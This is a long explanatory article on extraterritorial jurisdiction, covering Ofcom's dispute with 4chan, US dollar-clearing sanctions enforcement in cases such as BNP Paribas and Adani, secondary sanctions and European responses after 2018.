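# Extraterritorial jurisdiction and market access as leverage over firms that relocate

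## When may a state regulate a firm that has moved abroad?

Extraterritorial jurisdiction is the authority a state claims over people, property and conduct outside its borders. Governments have long used it against cartels, bribery, tax evasion and trade with their enemies, and have more recently extended it to data protection, online safety and artificial intelligence. It matters most where a company can avoid a country's rules by leaving, because companies that leave usually leave only in part.

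A software company that dislikes a new law at home can reincorporate in another country, move its headquarters and most of its engineers there, and rent servers in a third country. Its customers stay where they are, as do the stock exchange on which its shares trade, the banks that settle payments in the old country's currency, and any supplier whose product nobody else makes. Some of the engineers will also keep their old citizenship. Each of these links is a possible jurisdictional hook, a connection on which the old home state can base a claim to go on regulating the firm. Whether such a claim is lawful is a separate question from whether the state can enforce it.

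### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules that apply to particular people or conduct. Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority of its courts to decide a case. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel compliance by arrest, seizure or investigation. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality*, from the Transnational Litigation Blog, which American law professors run, explains that different rules govern each. Prescriptive jurisdiction reaches much further than enforcement jurisdiction, which normally stops at the border. For example, the police of one country may not arrest a person or seize a bank balance in another without that country's consent.

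Adjudicative jurisdiction is mostly a matter of domestic law, and it can prevent courts from applying a statute to foreign companies even when the legislature clearly meant it to apply abroad. The US Helms-Burton Act of 1996 allows lawsuits against companies that traffic in property confiscated by Cuba. According to *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part I)*, Congress wanted to discourage non-US companies from investing on the island, but American courts have been unable to apply the law to foreign companies that lack "minimum contacts" with the United States.

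A dispute between Britain and 4chan, a message board that operates from the United States, illustrates the gap between prescribing rules and enforcing them. The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* covers online services that have "links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it has a significant number of British users, treats Britain as a target market, or poses a material risk of significant harm to people there. The company needs no office or server in the country. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, argues that about 1.4 million people in Britain use 4chan each month and that the site advertises this, according to *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster*, a note on the dispute by the law firm Katten.

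In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan £450,000 for having no age checks on pornography, £50,000 for failing to assess the risk of illegal content and £20,000 for gaps in its terms of service. Ofcom's announcement, *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026), compares the site to an unsafe toy, which no company may sell to British children, wherever it is based. This is a fairly ordinary claim of prescriptive jurisdiction, but 4chan has refused to pay. Its lawyer answered a renewed demand with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, as Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports.

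4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit in September 2026 because Ofcom, as an arm of a foreign government, has immunity. Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, notes that Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment, or whether it could ever collect the fines in the United States. Contreras wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". The forums may have a good defense if Ofcom does try to collect the fines there. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge as saying that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties at all.

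Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and his title overstates what happened. Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would eventually have to accept that it could not recover the money. Ofcom has, however, collected little so far. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to the House of Lords, reported 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of that sum. Griffiths points out that Ofcom began with small, risky services, most of them overseas, and expects more from large companies. That seems right, since large companies usually have assets in Britain, where Ofcom can obtain a court judgment and send in bailiffs. If a company has no British assets, Ofcom must first find out who owns what, sometimes in countries whose company registers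 disclose little, and then persuade a local court to recognise the British judgment.

### The links that count

The modern law of prescriptive jurisdiction starts from a collision at sea on 2 August 1926. The French mail steamer *Lotus* cut the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* in two, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence. They then arrested him, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France protested that only the state whose flag a ship flies may try its officers for what they do on the high seas. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

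The court ruled for Turkey. In the passage reproduced in *The Case of the SS “Lotus”*, it held that a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another state" unless some rule permits it. But this rule did not, the court said, prevent a state from exercising jurisdiction at home over acts that took place abroad. Turkey could therefore try Demons for the effects of his conduct on a Turkish ship. It was able to arrest him only because the *Lotus* had continued to Constantinople. If the ship had turned back to Marseille, Turkey would have had the same right to legislate but could not have arrested him.

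The judgment has always had opponents. Judge Loder argued in dissent that, as a matter of logic, a state's criminal law cannot extend to what a foreigner does in foreign territory. Almost a century later, Serdy (2026) writes that the decision is almost universally disapproved of. Treaties have reversed its result for collisions at sea, but its wider point has lasted better. The American Society of Comparative Law's *Extraterritoriality in Comparative Perspective* finds that extraterritorial regulation is now pervasive, though still disputed.

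Few lawyers now read *Lotus* as leaving states free to regulate anything they like. The usual test, from the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law*, an influential American summary of the law from 2018, requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it seeks to regulate. Customary international law, the rules that grow out of what states do in the belief that the law binds them, recognises six such connections. A firm's relocation affects these connections very differently.

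| Basis | What the state may regulate | After the firm has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | People, property and conduct inside its borders | Still covers local sales, assets and branches |
| Effects | Foreign conduct with a substantial effect inside its borders | Still available, if the effect is substantial |
| Nationality | What its nationals do abroad | Gone for the company once both incorporation and principal place of business have left; remains for staff who are citizens |
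| Passive personality | Foreign conduct that harms its nationals | Available in principle, but widely accepted only for terrorism |
| Protective principle | Foreign conduct directed against its security or a few other fundamental interests, such as counterfeiting and espionage | Available, but seldom relevant to ordinary trade |
| Universal jurisdiction | Offences of universal concern, such as piracy, genocide and torture | The same as before |

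Relocation thus removes nationality, an important basis for jurisdiction. Customary law generally does not treat a company as a state's national merely because that state's citizens own or control it, so a company does not remain American or French just because its founder stays behind. The state can still base jurisdiction on territory and effects, and in practice most claims against firms that have moved rest on these.

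How much the test excludes is harder to say. TLB's *A Century of Changes in Extraterritoriality*, the text of a 2022 talk, gives an example of a link that its author considers too weak. In 2018 US prosecutors charged Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, with bank fraud. The charge arose from a meeting in Hong Kong with non-American banks, after which US banks kept doing business with Huawei. TLB's *New Paper on Currency-Based Jurisdiction in U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2026) makes a similar objection to US penalties for foreign payments that merely clear in dollars through New York. These are a scholar's opinions, and US prosecutors have acted on the opposite view.

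International law also does not rank competing claims to jurisdiction. An earlier edition of the *Restatement* held that a state must weigh its own interest in regulating against the interests of other states. The 2018 edition dropped this requirement, finding too little support for it in state practice. A firm that moves from one country to another may therefore be subject to the laws of both, and no general rule gives priority to those of its new home.

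### Effects on the home market

Effects jurisdiction has the most contentious history of the bases that survive a firm's move abroad. In 1909 the US Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, applied only to conduct in the United States, as TLB notes. An American company could therefore, in principle, avoid the Act by arranging its price-fixing abroad.

The courts abandoned that position in the *Alcoa* case (1945), whose facts come close to a relocation. In 1928 Alcoa, the American aluminium producer, transferred most of its foreign properties to a new Canadian company, Aluminum Limited. Limited then joined European producers in a cartel that restricted output. A federal appeals court in New York held that agreements made abroad between foreigners broke American law if the parties intended to affect imports into the United States and did so. Under this rule,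 called the effects doctrine, a state may regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory.

Many European governments at the time encouraged cartels in some industries and resented the new doctrine. The dispute peaked in the 1970s and 1980s, when foreign governments filed formal protests in American cases and Britain passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to obstruct the enforcement of US antitrust law. Then the objectors adopted the practice themselves. In 1988 the European Court of Justice upheld the use of European competition law against producers outside the Community. TLB counts this as adopting the effects principle, although the court based its reasoning on where the producers had implemented their agreement. China's Anti-Monopoly Law of 2008 covers monopolistic practices abroad that restrict competition in the Chinese market. Customary law depends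 on how states react to one another's claims, so this imitation did more to legitimise the doctrine than any American judgment could.

*Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993) settled how far American antitrust law reaches abroad. Several US states accused London reinsurers, companies that insure other insurers, of conspiring to restrict the liability cover on sale in the United States. The reinsurers replied that British law allowed what they had done. The Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act applies to companies' conduct abroad if they intended it to have "some substantial effect in the United States" and it had one. By five votes to four, the Court saw no real conflict between the two countries' laws, because the reinsurers could have obeyed both. A relocated firm therefore cannot defend its conduct by showing that its new home permits it. An American court would see a conflict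 of this kind only if the new home required the conduct. Some governments that want to protect their firms have therefore made it illegal to comply with certain foreign laws.

### When American statutes stop at the border

A state may also decline to use the authority international law allows it. American courts presume that a federal statute does not apply abroad, and this presumption against extraterritoriality restrains US law more than any rule of customary international law does. According to TLB, the presumption now has two steps. A court first looks for a clear indication that Congress meant the provision to apply abroad. If it finds none, it identifies the provision's "focus", the thing Congress was trying to regulate, and decides whether the case is domestic in that respect.

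*Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) shows that the second step can decide a case. Australian investors who had bought shares in Australia sued over a fraud that they traced partly to Florida. The Supreme Court held that the main US ban on securities fraud focuses on the purchase or sale of the shares, not on the deception. The ban therefore did not cover the investors, who had not bought in the United States. So a company that moves its headquarters to Singapore but keeps its New York listing is still subject to the ban, but the ban does not protect shareholders who buy on a foreign exchange, even if the executives lied in Florida.

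*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) concerned the first step. The European Community sued the American cigarette maker under RICO, the US statute against racketeering, accusing it of involvement in a money-laundering scheme. RICO offences are built from other crimes, some of which expressly cover acts abroad. The Court took this as a clear enough indication that RICO reaches foreign racketeering to the same extent. The Community still lost, because the Court required private claimants to show an injury in the United States. The Court tightened the second step in *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), a trademark dispute. It held by five votes to four that, unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, some conduct relevant to the statute's focus must take place in the United States, and that effects there are not enough.

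The presumption against extraterritoriality concerns what Congress meant, so Congress can override it. In 1991 Congress extended the ban on employment discrimination to US citizens who work abroad, with exceptions for discrimination that local law requires and for foreign employers that no American company controls. A firm that moves abroad and leaves American control would fall within the second exception, but a legislature worried about relocation could write that exception differently. For a new statute aimed at firms that leave, the presumption is mainly a reason to draft carefully.

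### Selling in a market as a basis for worldwide rules

The effects doctrine bases a state's jurisdiction on harm within its territory. Some newer laws go further and treat a firm's buying or selling in the state's market as grounds for regulating its conduct everywhere. A 2019 Dutch law on child labour, which the government held back while it waited for European rules, would require any company that sells goods or services to Dutch consumers to investigate its supply chain worldwide and declare that it had done so. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal for a directive on corporate due diligence covered non-European companies with net revenue above €150 million in the EU, or €40 million in sensitive sectors such as textiles and mining. It would have made them responsible for environmental damage and human rights abuses by subsidiaries and established suppliers anywhere in the world.

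Supporters of such laws argue that a shopper in Rotterdam has an interest in whether children made a shirt, as well as in whether its dye is poisonous. The same idea appears in the preamble to the Dutch law, which refers to letting consumers buy "in good conscience". On this view, the state is setting terms for sales on its own soil. The legal scholar Timothy Meyer sees a general shift from regulating goods where companies make them to regulating them where people consume them, with carbon emissions as another example. There is also a commercial motive, since domestic firms accept costly duties more readily if their foreign competitors bear them as well, and they have less reason to leave if leaving does not end the duty.

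Cedric Ryngaert, a leading writer on jurisdiction, objects that a trigger of this kind has no natural limit. Large companies sell nearly everywhere, so if one sale is enough to bring a company's worldwide conduct under a country's law, nearly every state may regulate nearly every multinational, and a state with a slight link can displace the one with the strongest. In practice only states with large markets attempt this, since a company would sooner leave a small market than reorganise its factories for it, but this means that purchasing power sets the limit that legal principle was supposed to set.

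Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, argues that a state can satisfy every test of prescriptive jurisdiction and still violate international law, because peoples have a right to determine the laws that govern them and extraterritorial laws impose rules to which they never agreed. He makes exceptions for a state's own expatriates, if they keep their political rights, and for norms that the other people has accepted, for instance by treaty. His examples of overreach include American antitrust law and European data protection law. Criddle acknowledges that few international lawyers share his starting point, and the practice of the large economies is contrary to his view. His argument also has less force against a rule that governs only the product crossing the border than against one that uses the sale of a product to govern the whole company, as the laws now in dispute tend to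 do.

Customary law requires a genuine connection, but that requirement does not decide between these positions. Whether a sale creates such a connection to conduct abroad depends largely on whether other states object or come to accept the claim, as they eventually did with antitrust. Until that is settled, the limits on such claims are mostly diplomatic and economic.

### Authority and leverage

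Authority here means the legal right to make a rule for a firm, and leverage means the ability to make the firm worse off if it disobeys. Ofcom has at least a respectable claim to authority over 4chan but very little leverage. It can ask a British court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw their services from a site that breaks the rules, or internet providers to block it. But Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, writes that his client has "already priced that in".

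A state can also have leverage over a foreign company when its authority to regulate that company is doubtful. TLB points out that international law does not oblige countries to open their markets unless they have promised to do so in a treaty. A state with no right to command a foreign company may therefore still refuse to let it in, or admit it only on conditions. The company is legally free to refuse those conditions, but it will probably accept them if it needs the market. Market-access leverage is the power a state gets over a firm from being able to shut it out of a market it wants. It lets a regulator that cannot arrest anyone abroad still get results there.

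A state can withhold access to customers, finance or suppliers from a firm that has moved abroad. Access to customers is the most familiar of these. A government decides who may sell to people on its territory, and if it cannot reach the seller, it can act through intermediaries such as app stores, banks and internet providers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which binds many companies with no office in Europe, relies partly on this power. Access to finance includes investors, stock exchanges, bank accounts and, above all, the ability to pay in a currency that the firm's trading partners will accept. This gives the United States leverage over companies that sell nothing to Americans. Access to suppliers matters when a firm needs inputs that it cannot get elsewhere. The American foreign direct product rule, for example, extends US export controls to goods that foreigners make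 abroad with specified US technology. The strength of each kind of leverage depends on how easily the firm can find a substitute, and a lost national market is often easier to replace than the dollar or the most advanced chips.

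## How does using the dollar bring a foreign firm under US law?

A company that has given up its American customers often still prices its contracts in dollars, because foreign suppliers and lenders want to be paid in them. Most of those payments pass through banks in the United States, even when payer and payee are both elsewhere. The US government treats this as a link to its territory, and on that basis has penalised foreign companies for trade that involved no American port or customer.

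### The route of a dollar payment

Suppose that a software company has moved from California to Singapore. It owes $1 million to the owner of a data centre in Malaysia, under a contract that calls for dollars. The money usually moves in four steps:

1. The company tells its bank in Singapore to pay, and the bank deducts $1 million from the company's dollar account.
2. The Singapore bank sends an instruction to a bank in New York where it has a correspondent account. This is an account that one bank holds at another to make payments in the second bank's currency. The New York bank deducts $1 million from it.
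3. The New York bank transfers the money to the American bank where the Malaysian bank has its own correspondent account. It can use Fedwire, which the US Federal Reserve runs and which settles each payment separately and at once. Or it can use CHIPS, a private system that offsets payments against one another so that banks need less cash.
4. The second American bank credits the Malaysian bank, which credits the owner of the data centre.

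Dollar clearing is the settlement of dollar payments between banks. US law applies from the second step, when the New York bank acts on the instruction. The foreign company has dealt only with a foreign bank until then, but the New York bank is an American bank providing a service on American soil, so sanctions bind it wherever the two companies are. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *How Can U.S. Secondary Sanctions as Foreign Overriding Mandatory Rules Intervene* (2022), foreign banks that use Fedwire or CHIPS expose themselves to US federal and New York law because an American institution takes part in the transfer. If both foreign banks use the same New York correspondent, it can skip the third step by moving the money between two accounts on its own books, but US law still applies.

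A dollar payment can avoid the United States. If the software company and the data centre had accounts at the same Singapore bank, that bank could deduct dollars from one account and add them to the other. But no bank can serve all its customers this way, because many of them need to pay people who bank elsewhere. *Dollar and the United States Exorbitant Power to Sanction* explains that to offer dollar payments regularly, a bank must have a relationship with a bank under US law, or with a foreign bank that has such a relationship. The article calls this access a matter of life or death for a bank with international clients.

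### Causing an American bank to break the law

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the Act lets him prohibit financial transactions by people, or involving property, "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) writes and enforces the detailed regulations. Its North Korean regulations, for instance, forbid Americans to export services to the country, and OFAC treats clearing a payment for a North Korean purchase as exporting a financial service.

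An Indian or British company is not itself subject to that ban. But in 2007 Congress amended IEEPA to make it unlawful to cause a violation as well. A foreign company can therefore break US law by sending an American bank a payment that the bank is barred from handling. This is true even if the bank does not know about the problem, and it usually does not, because the payment message leaves out the North Korean or Iranian party.

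OFAC can impose civil penalties without proving intent, while criminal prosecutors must show that the defendant acted wilfully. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is a fixed sum (about $357,000 in 2023) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

A legislature could use the same design to enforce rules other than sanctions on countries. It could forbid its banks to serve firms that break a given rule, then penalise foreigners who cause the banks to serve them. It would need to define the forbidden payments clearly enough for a bank's software to detect them, which is easier with a list of names than with a standard of conduct.

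### How slight the link can be

Godfrey Phillips India, a tobacco manufacturer in Mumbai, sold 79,200 kilograms of tobacco in 2017 to a Thai company acting for a North Korean customer. Its managers discussed whether to name North Korea on the shipping documents, and decided to list the Thai company as the customer and China as the destination. The tobacco went to the Chinese port of Dalian, and the Thai company sent it on to North Korea.

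Godfrey Phillips asked to be paid in dollars, and four companies in Hong Kong sent it five payments worth about $369,000. According to OFAC (2023), three American institutions cleared four of these payments on their way to a non-US bank in India. The fifth went to the Indian branch of a US bank, and OFAC's sanctions apply to US banks' foreign branches. So the currency created the American link in four payments, and the company's choice of bank also created one in the fifth. Godfrey Phillips agreed to pay $332,500, against a maximum penalty of about $1.78 million. If it had asked for rupees at an Indian bank, OFAC would probably have had no violation to allege.

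British Arab Commercial Bank, in London, had no offices or business under US jurisdiction and tried to keep its Sudanese payments out of New York. It provided dollar accounts to at least seven Sudanese institutions, including the central bank, while the United States had sanctions on Sudan. To serve them, it opened a dollar account at another non-US bank, in a country that imported Sudanese oil. The clients' payments then took place as bookkeeping entries, and OFAC accepted that none of them passed through the US financial system.

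The account still needed dollars. JD Supra's *UK Bank Agrees to Pay $4 Million to Settle OFAC Sudanese Sanctions* describes how the bank topped it up with large periodic transfers, which a European institution routed through banks in the United States. OFAC treated 72 of these transfers, worth $190.7 million between 2010 and 2014, as violations. Several employees, one of them on the compliance team, knew how the bank funded the account. According to OFAC, they believed that everything, including the top-ups, would stay outside the United States.

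OFAC started from a penalty of $381 million and settled for $4 million. WorldECR's *UK-based bank to pay $4m to settle OFAC charges* (2019) attributes the reduction to OFAC's discussions with Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority about how much the bank could afford to pay. The warning to other banks may have mattered more than the money. The law firm Steptoe concluded in *OFAC's Case Against British Arab Commercial Bank and Offshore Use* that OFAC now expects foreign institutions to examine how they fund their dollar accounts, including whether their foreign partners deal with the US financial system. A company cannot easily make such checks itself, so it relies on its bank to be cautious.

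BNP Paribas, the largest French bank, paid far more. In 2014 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act, an older statute that covers Cuba. Business with Cuba was legal in France, but the bank had moved billions of dollars through the US financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*. It had kept the clients' names out of payment messages so that American banks would not stop the transfers.

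In May 2015 a federal judge ordered the bank to forfeit $8,833,600,000 and pay a fine of $140 million. According to Constantine Cannon's *May 1, 2015* (2016), this was the largest financial penalty in any criminal case up to then, and the first time a financial institution had been convicted and sentenced for breaking US sanctions. New York's banking regulator also barred some of the bank's business lines from clearing dollars through its New York branch for a year.

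BNP Paribas could have lost that branch and its licence to operate there, so American authorities had ordinary means of enforcement against it. They had no such means against the London bank or Godfrey Phillips. Both settled anyway, presumably because a dispute with OFAC can make other banks unwilling to handle a company's dollars.

### How much enforcement depends on the dollar

Abely and Anderson (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, were the first to count how often OFAC relies on dollar clearing. They examined all 127 enforcement actions that OFAC made public between 20 January 2017 and 20 January 2025, covering Donald Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency. For each action, they recorded the penalty or settlement and every link to the United States that OFAC disclosed. They call a claim that rests on the use of dollars "currency-based jurisdiction".

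| Link to the United States | Actions | Penalties and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar clearing alone | 18 (14%) | $1.2 billion (39%) |
| Dollar clearing and, usually, another link | 8 (6%) | $675 million (21%) |
| Other links only | 101 (80%) | $1.2 billion (40%) |

Dollar-based cases made up about 20% of the actions and 60% of the penalties by value. The 60% figure is sensitive to a few very large settlements. The largest, $969 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, did not depend on dollar clearing because Binance had American customers. Without it, the dollar-based share would be about 87%. The share would be much lower without three groups that paid most of the $1.9 billion in dollar-based penalties: Standard Chartered, UniCredit and British American Tobacco. The dollar-based share of actions is steadier, at roughly one in five under both presidents.

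The study depends on what OFAC chose to publish, so a case may look purely dollar-based because OFAC left out another link. The authors can also be a little generous with the label. They put Godfrey Phillips in the first row of the table, although one of its five payments went to a branch of an American bank. But the study covers only OFAC, so it leaves out criminal penalties like the one BNP Paribas paid.

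Enforcement also affects companies that OFAC never investigates, so the penalties understate its effect. Abely and Anderson note that after a large settlement, a bank tends to restrict what its customers may do, sometimes beyond what the sanctions require, and may withdraw from a region entirely. A firm that has moved abroad is probably more likely to be refused by its own bank than contacted by OFAC.

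In Trump's second term the pattern seemed to change. OFAC announced fifteen enforcement actions between January 2025 and 15 May 2026. Each involved an American person or company, conduct in the United States, or both, and none rested on the dollar alone. Abely and Anderson cautioned that this might not last.

On 18 May 2026 Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, agreed to pay $275 million over shipments of liquefied petroleum gas. From November 2023 it had bought 35 cargoes from a trader in Dubai who said the gas came from Oman and Iraq, but it came from Iran. OFAC (2026) accepted that the shipping documents did not mention Iran and that Adani had checked the parties against the sanctions list. But it found that Adani had been reckless, because the prices were implausibly low, the ships behaved suspiciously and outsiders had warned the company about the gas.

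American banks processed dollar payments for 32 of the cargoes, worth $192.1 million, and OFAC alleged 32 violations. Payments for the other three were entirely in dirhams, the currency of the United Arab Emirates, or never went through. OFAC did not count those cargoes, although that gas was also Iranian, and its release named no other American link. The case suggests that OFAC had not given up dollar-based jurisdiction in 2025, and perhaps had only lacked a suitable case. It also shows that a firm can avoid this basis for jurisdiction by paying in another currency, if the seller will accept it.

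Other settlements later in 2026 had more conventional links to the United States. One was with a US permanent resident who had co-founded an Iranian software company in 1987 and had advised it, according to *September 10, 2026* (2026) on the sanctions news site Mr. Sanctions. Another was with Bank of America, as TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration's Anti-Corruption Priorities* reports.

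### Is clearing a payment enough?

The US government classes these cases as primary sanctions, which prohibit conduct linked to the sanctioning state, because a dollar wire transfer normally cannot settle without at least one American institution. On this view, the government does not need secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealings with no US link. The foreign company causes a bank in New York to perform a prohibited service there by asking for dollars. States have long prosecuted people who arrange from abroad for someone to commit an offence in their territory.

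American judges have accepted this reasoning as an interpretation of US law. In 2020 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction of Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a manager at the Turkish state bank Halkbank, for his part in a scheme to move Iranian money. It relied on the fact that the scheme led US banks to provide services to Iran. But the court was interpreting sanctions regulations and did not decide whether customary international law allowed them to reach that far.

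William Dodge, an American law professor who helped to write the *Restatement (Fourth)*, thinks that using the dollar does not bring a foreign firm under US law. He considers the effects doctrine the most plausible basis for such cases, but thinks the effect is not substantial enough. Writing for TLB, he argues that clearing a payment between two foreigners, which begins and ends abroad, does not disrupt the American financial system in any way. The payment may well weaken US sanctions, but Dodge does not count this as a domestic effect because it happens in Iran or North Korea. The legal scholar Patrick Terry, whom Abely and Anderson quote, also rejects the argument from territory, because he holds that clearing is not a "substantial" part of the business transaction.

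Nobody seriously doubts that the United States may forbid a bank in New York to handle money for North Korea, or tell it to reject a payment. Dodge and Terry object when the government goes further and penalises a Mumbai company for a sale between India and North Korea on the grounds that the bank briefly handled the payment. The government's case is stronger when the foreign party deliberately deceived the American bank, as BNP Paribas did, because the deception was aimed at New York. It is weaker against Adani, which OFAC accused of ignoring warnings about its supplier. In the London bank's case, only the money that topped up the account passed through the United States, not the Sudanese payments themselves.

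Other governments' responses also matter, as they did with antitrust. Britain's bank regulator discussed with OFAC how much the London bank could afford to pay. One might expect a government that thought the whole US claim of jurisdiction unlawful to object instead, but a banking supervisor does not speak for Britain on international law.

Dodge's argument also matters in American law, because American courts try to read statutes so that they do not violate international law. IEEPA covers only transactions by persons, or involving property, subject to US jurisdiction. TLB concludes that if customary international law gives the United States no jurisdiction over a payment that merely clears in New York, IEEPA does not authorise the president to penalise it. Congress could override international law, but Dodge says that it would have to do so expressly. The government can fairly answer that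 Congress amended IEEPA to add liability for causing a violation, which seems meant for people whom the sanctions do not bind directly. But the amendment does not mention foreigners or foreign transactions, so it is hardly the express statement that Dodge has in mind.

If he is right, OFAC would lose its basis for the cases that rest on clearing alone, which brought in 39% of the penalties in Abely and Anderson's data. It could still base many of the remaining dollar-based cases on their other links to the United States. Abely and Anderson take no position on the law.

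Courts have had few chances to decide the question for companies, because companies rarely contest these cases. Challenging OFAC means years of litigation, during which banks may decline to handle the company's dollar payments. Settling is often cheaper. Godfrey Phillips, for example, paid slightly less than it had received for the tobacco.

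## What do secondary sanctions add, and can blocking laws stop them?

A foreign firm can often escape primary sanctions by keeping American banks, goods and staff out of a deal, as with the gas that Adani paid for in dirhams. Secondary sanctions cover much of what primary sanctions miss, because the United States can cut foreigners off from its economy even over deals with no American link.

### The choice a bank faces

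Suppose a bank in Istanbul handles payments in lira for a company that sells machine parts to a Russian arms factory. No dollars move and no American takes part, so OFAC cannot fine the bank for causing a violation, but it can make the bank choose between this customer and its correspondent accounts in New York. The bank may legally keep the customer, but without those accounts it would struggle to make dollar payments for its other customers.

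Executive Order 14114, which President Joe Biden signed on 22 December 2023, authorised this threat against banks that serve Russia's arms industry. Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia’s Military-Industrial Base* explains that the order lets the Treasury choose between two penalties. An account restriction forbids American banks to open correspondent accounts for the foreign bank, and either closes its existing accounts or puts strict conditions on them. The bank loses its own route to dollar clearing but keeps its property, and Americans may still do other business with it. A full asset freeze blocks everything the bank owns in the United States and forbids Americans almost all dealings with it. OFAC also adds the bank to its main blacklist, the Specially Designated Nationals list, which banks around the world check before they accept a customer.

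An account restriction does little to a bank that hardly uses dollars. In 2012 the United States barred China's Bank of Kunlun from holding correspondent accounts because it had served Iranian banks. Kunlun, which belonged to a Chinese state oil company, continued its Iranian business in other currencies. It had already suffered the penalty, so the threat of it no longer deterred the bank.

Banks respond differently to the threat because they have different amounts to lose. If the Istanbul bank earns $2 million a year from exporters to Russia and would lose $500 million without its New York accounts, it should drop the exporters if it thinks the risk of punishment is above 0.4%. A small provincial bank that earns the same $2 million but would lose only $5 million can accept a risk of up to 40%. The threat therefore drives out large international banks first and leaves the trade to institutions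 with little to lose.

### Why banks refuse lawful business

The same calculation leads to over-compliance, where firms refuse business that the sanctions allow. A bank loses only a little revenue by dropping a lawful customer, but it may lose its access to dollars if it misjudges an unlawful one. Checking a payment also often costs more than the payment earns.

The wording of sanctions also makes banks and companies more cautious. Executive Order 14114 covers any "significant transaction" involving Russia's military-industrial base, and a bank can be sanctioned under it without knowing what its customer was selling. Most earlier secondary sanctions applied only to foreigners who acted knowingly. The law firm Morrison Foerster expected OFAC to consider a bank's knowledge anyway, but a bank cannot rely on that. Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, says many multinationals block all dealings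 with blacklisted companies worldwide, even those OFAC's rules permit.

Over-compliance reduces the work Washington has to do, because private compliance departments do most of the enforcement. It also makes it hard for Washington to limit the threat's effects to the trade it wants to stop. American sanctions on Iran exempt food and medicine, for example, but exporters of medicine have had great trouble finding a bank that will take an Iranian payment.

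### Iran after 2018

In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the US from the 2015 agreement under which Iran had limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The European Union, Britain, China and Russia still supported the agreement, and trade with Iran remained legal in Europe. The US restored its secondary sanctions in two stages, in August and November. This was a fairly clean test of whether American pressure could outweigh the wishes of European governments.

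The French oil company Total had signed a contract to develop part of South Pars, the world's largest gas field. It announced that it would leave unless Washington gave it a waiver from US sanctions. Total said American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing, Americans held more than 30% of its shares, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Total got no waiver and left. Maersk, Siemens and Peugeot's parent company also stopped or wound down their Iranian business. EU trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

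France, Germany and Britain tried to keep some trade with Iran going through INSTEX, a company they founded in Paris in January 2019. It was meant to avoid sending money across the Iranian border. A European importer of Iranian pistachios would pay a European exporter of medicine, while in Iran the buyer of the medicine would pay the pistachio grower. INSTEX would keep the accounts, and no commercial bank would have to deal with Iran.

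INSTEX could only work if Europe bought about as much from Iran as it sold there. Oil had been by far the largest Iranian export to Europe, and INSTEX did not handle oil. It completed one transaction, a sale of medical goods worth around €500,000 in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. They blamed Iran for blocking further deals, but Iran's lack of interest is understandable, since it wanted to sell oil. Even if Iran had been more willing, it would have had to find European companies prepared to use a channel that American officials had openly criticised.

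Iran's oil exports, by contrast, collapsed at first and then recovered, because private Chinese refiners, known as teapots, bought the oil at a discount. According to 信報財經新聞's *美國難阻中國「茶壺」煉油廠購買伊朗石油* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report that draws on The New York Times, China's three big state oil companies avoid Iranian crude because they have extensive ties to Western banks. Many teapots have almost no business abroad, and observers believe they pay mostly in yuan or cryptocurrency. Ships transfer the oil to other ships near Malaysia, which obscures its origin. The tracking company Kpler estimated that China received about 1.2 million barrels of Iranian oil a day in 2026 up to late August, only slightly less than a year earlier.

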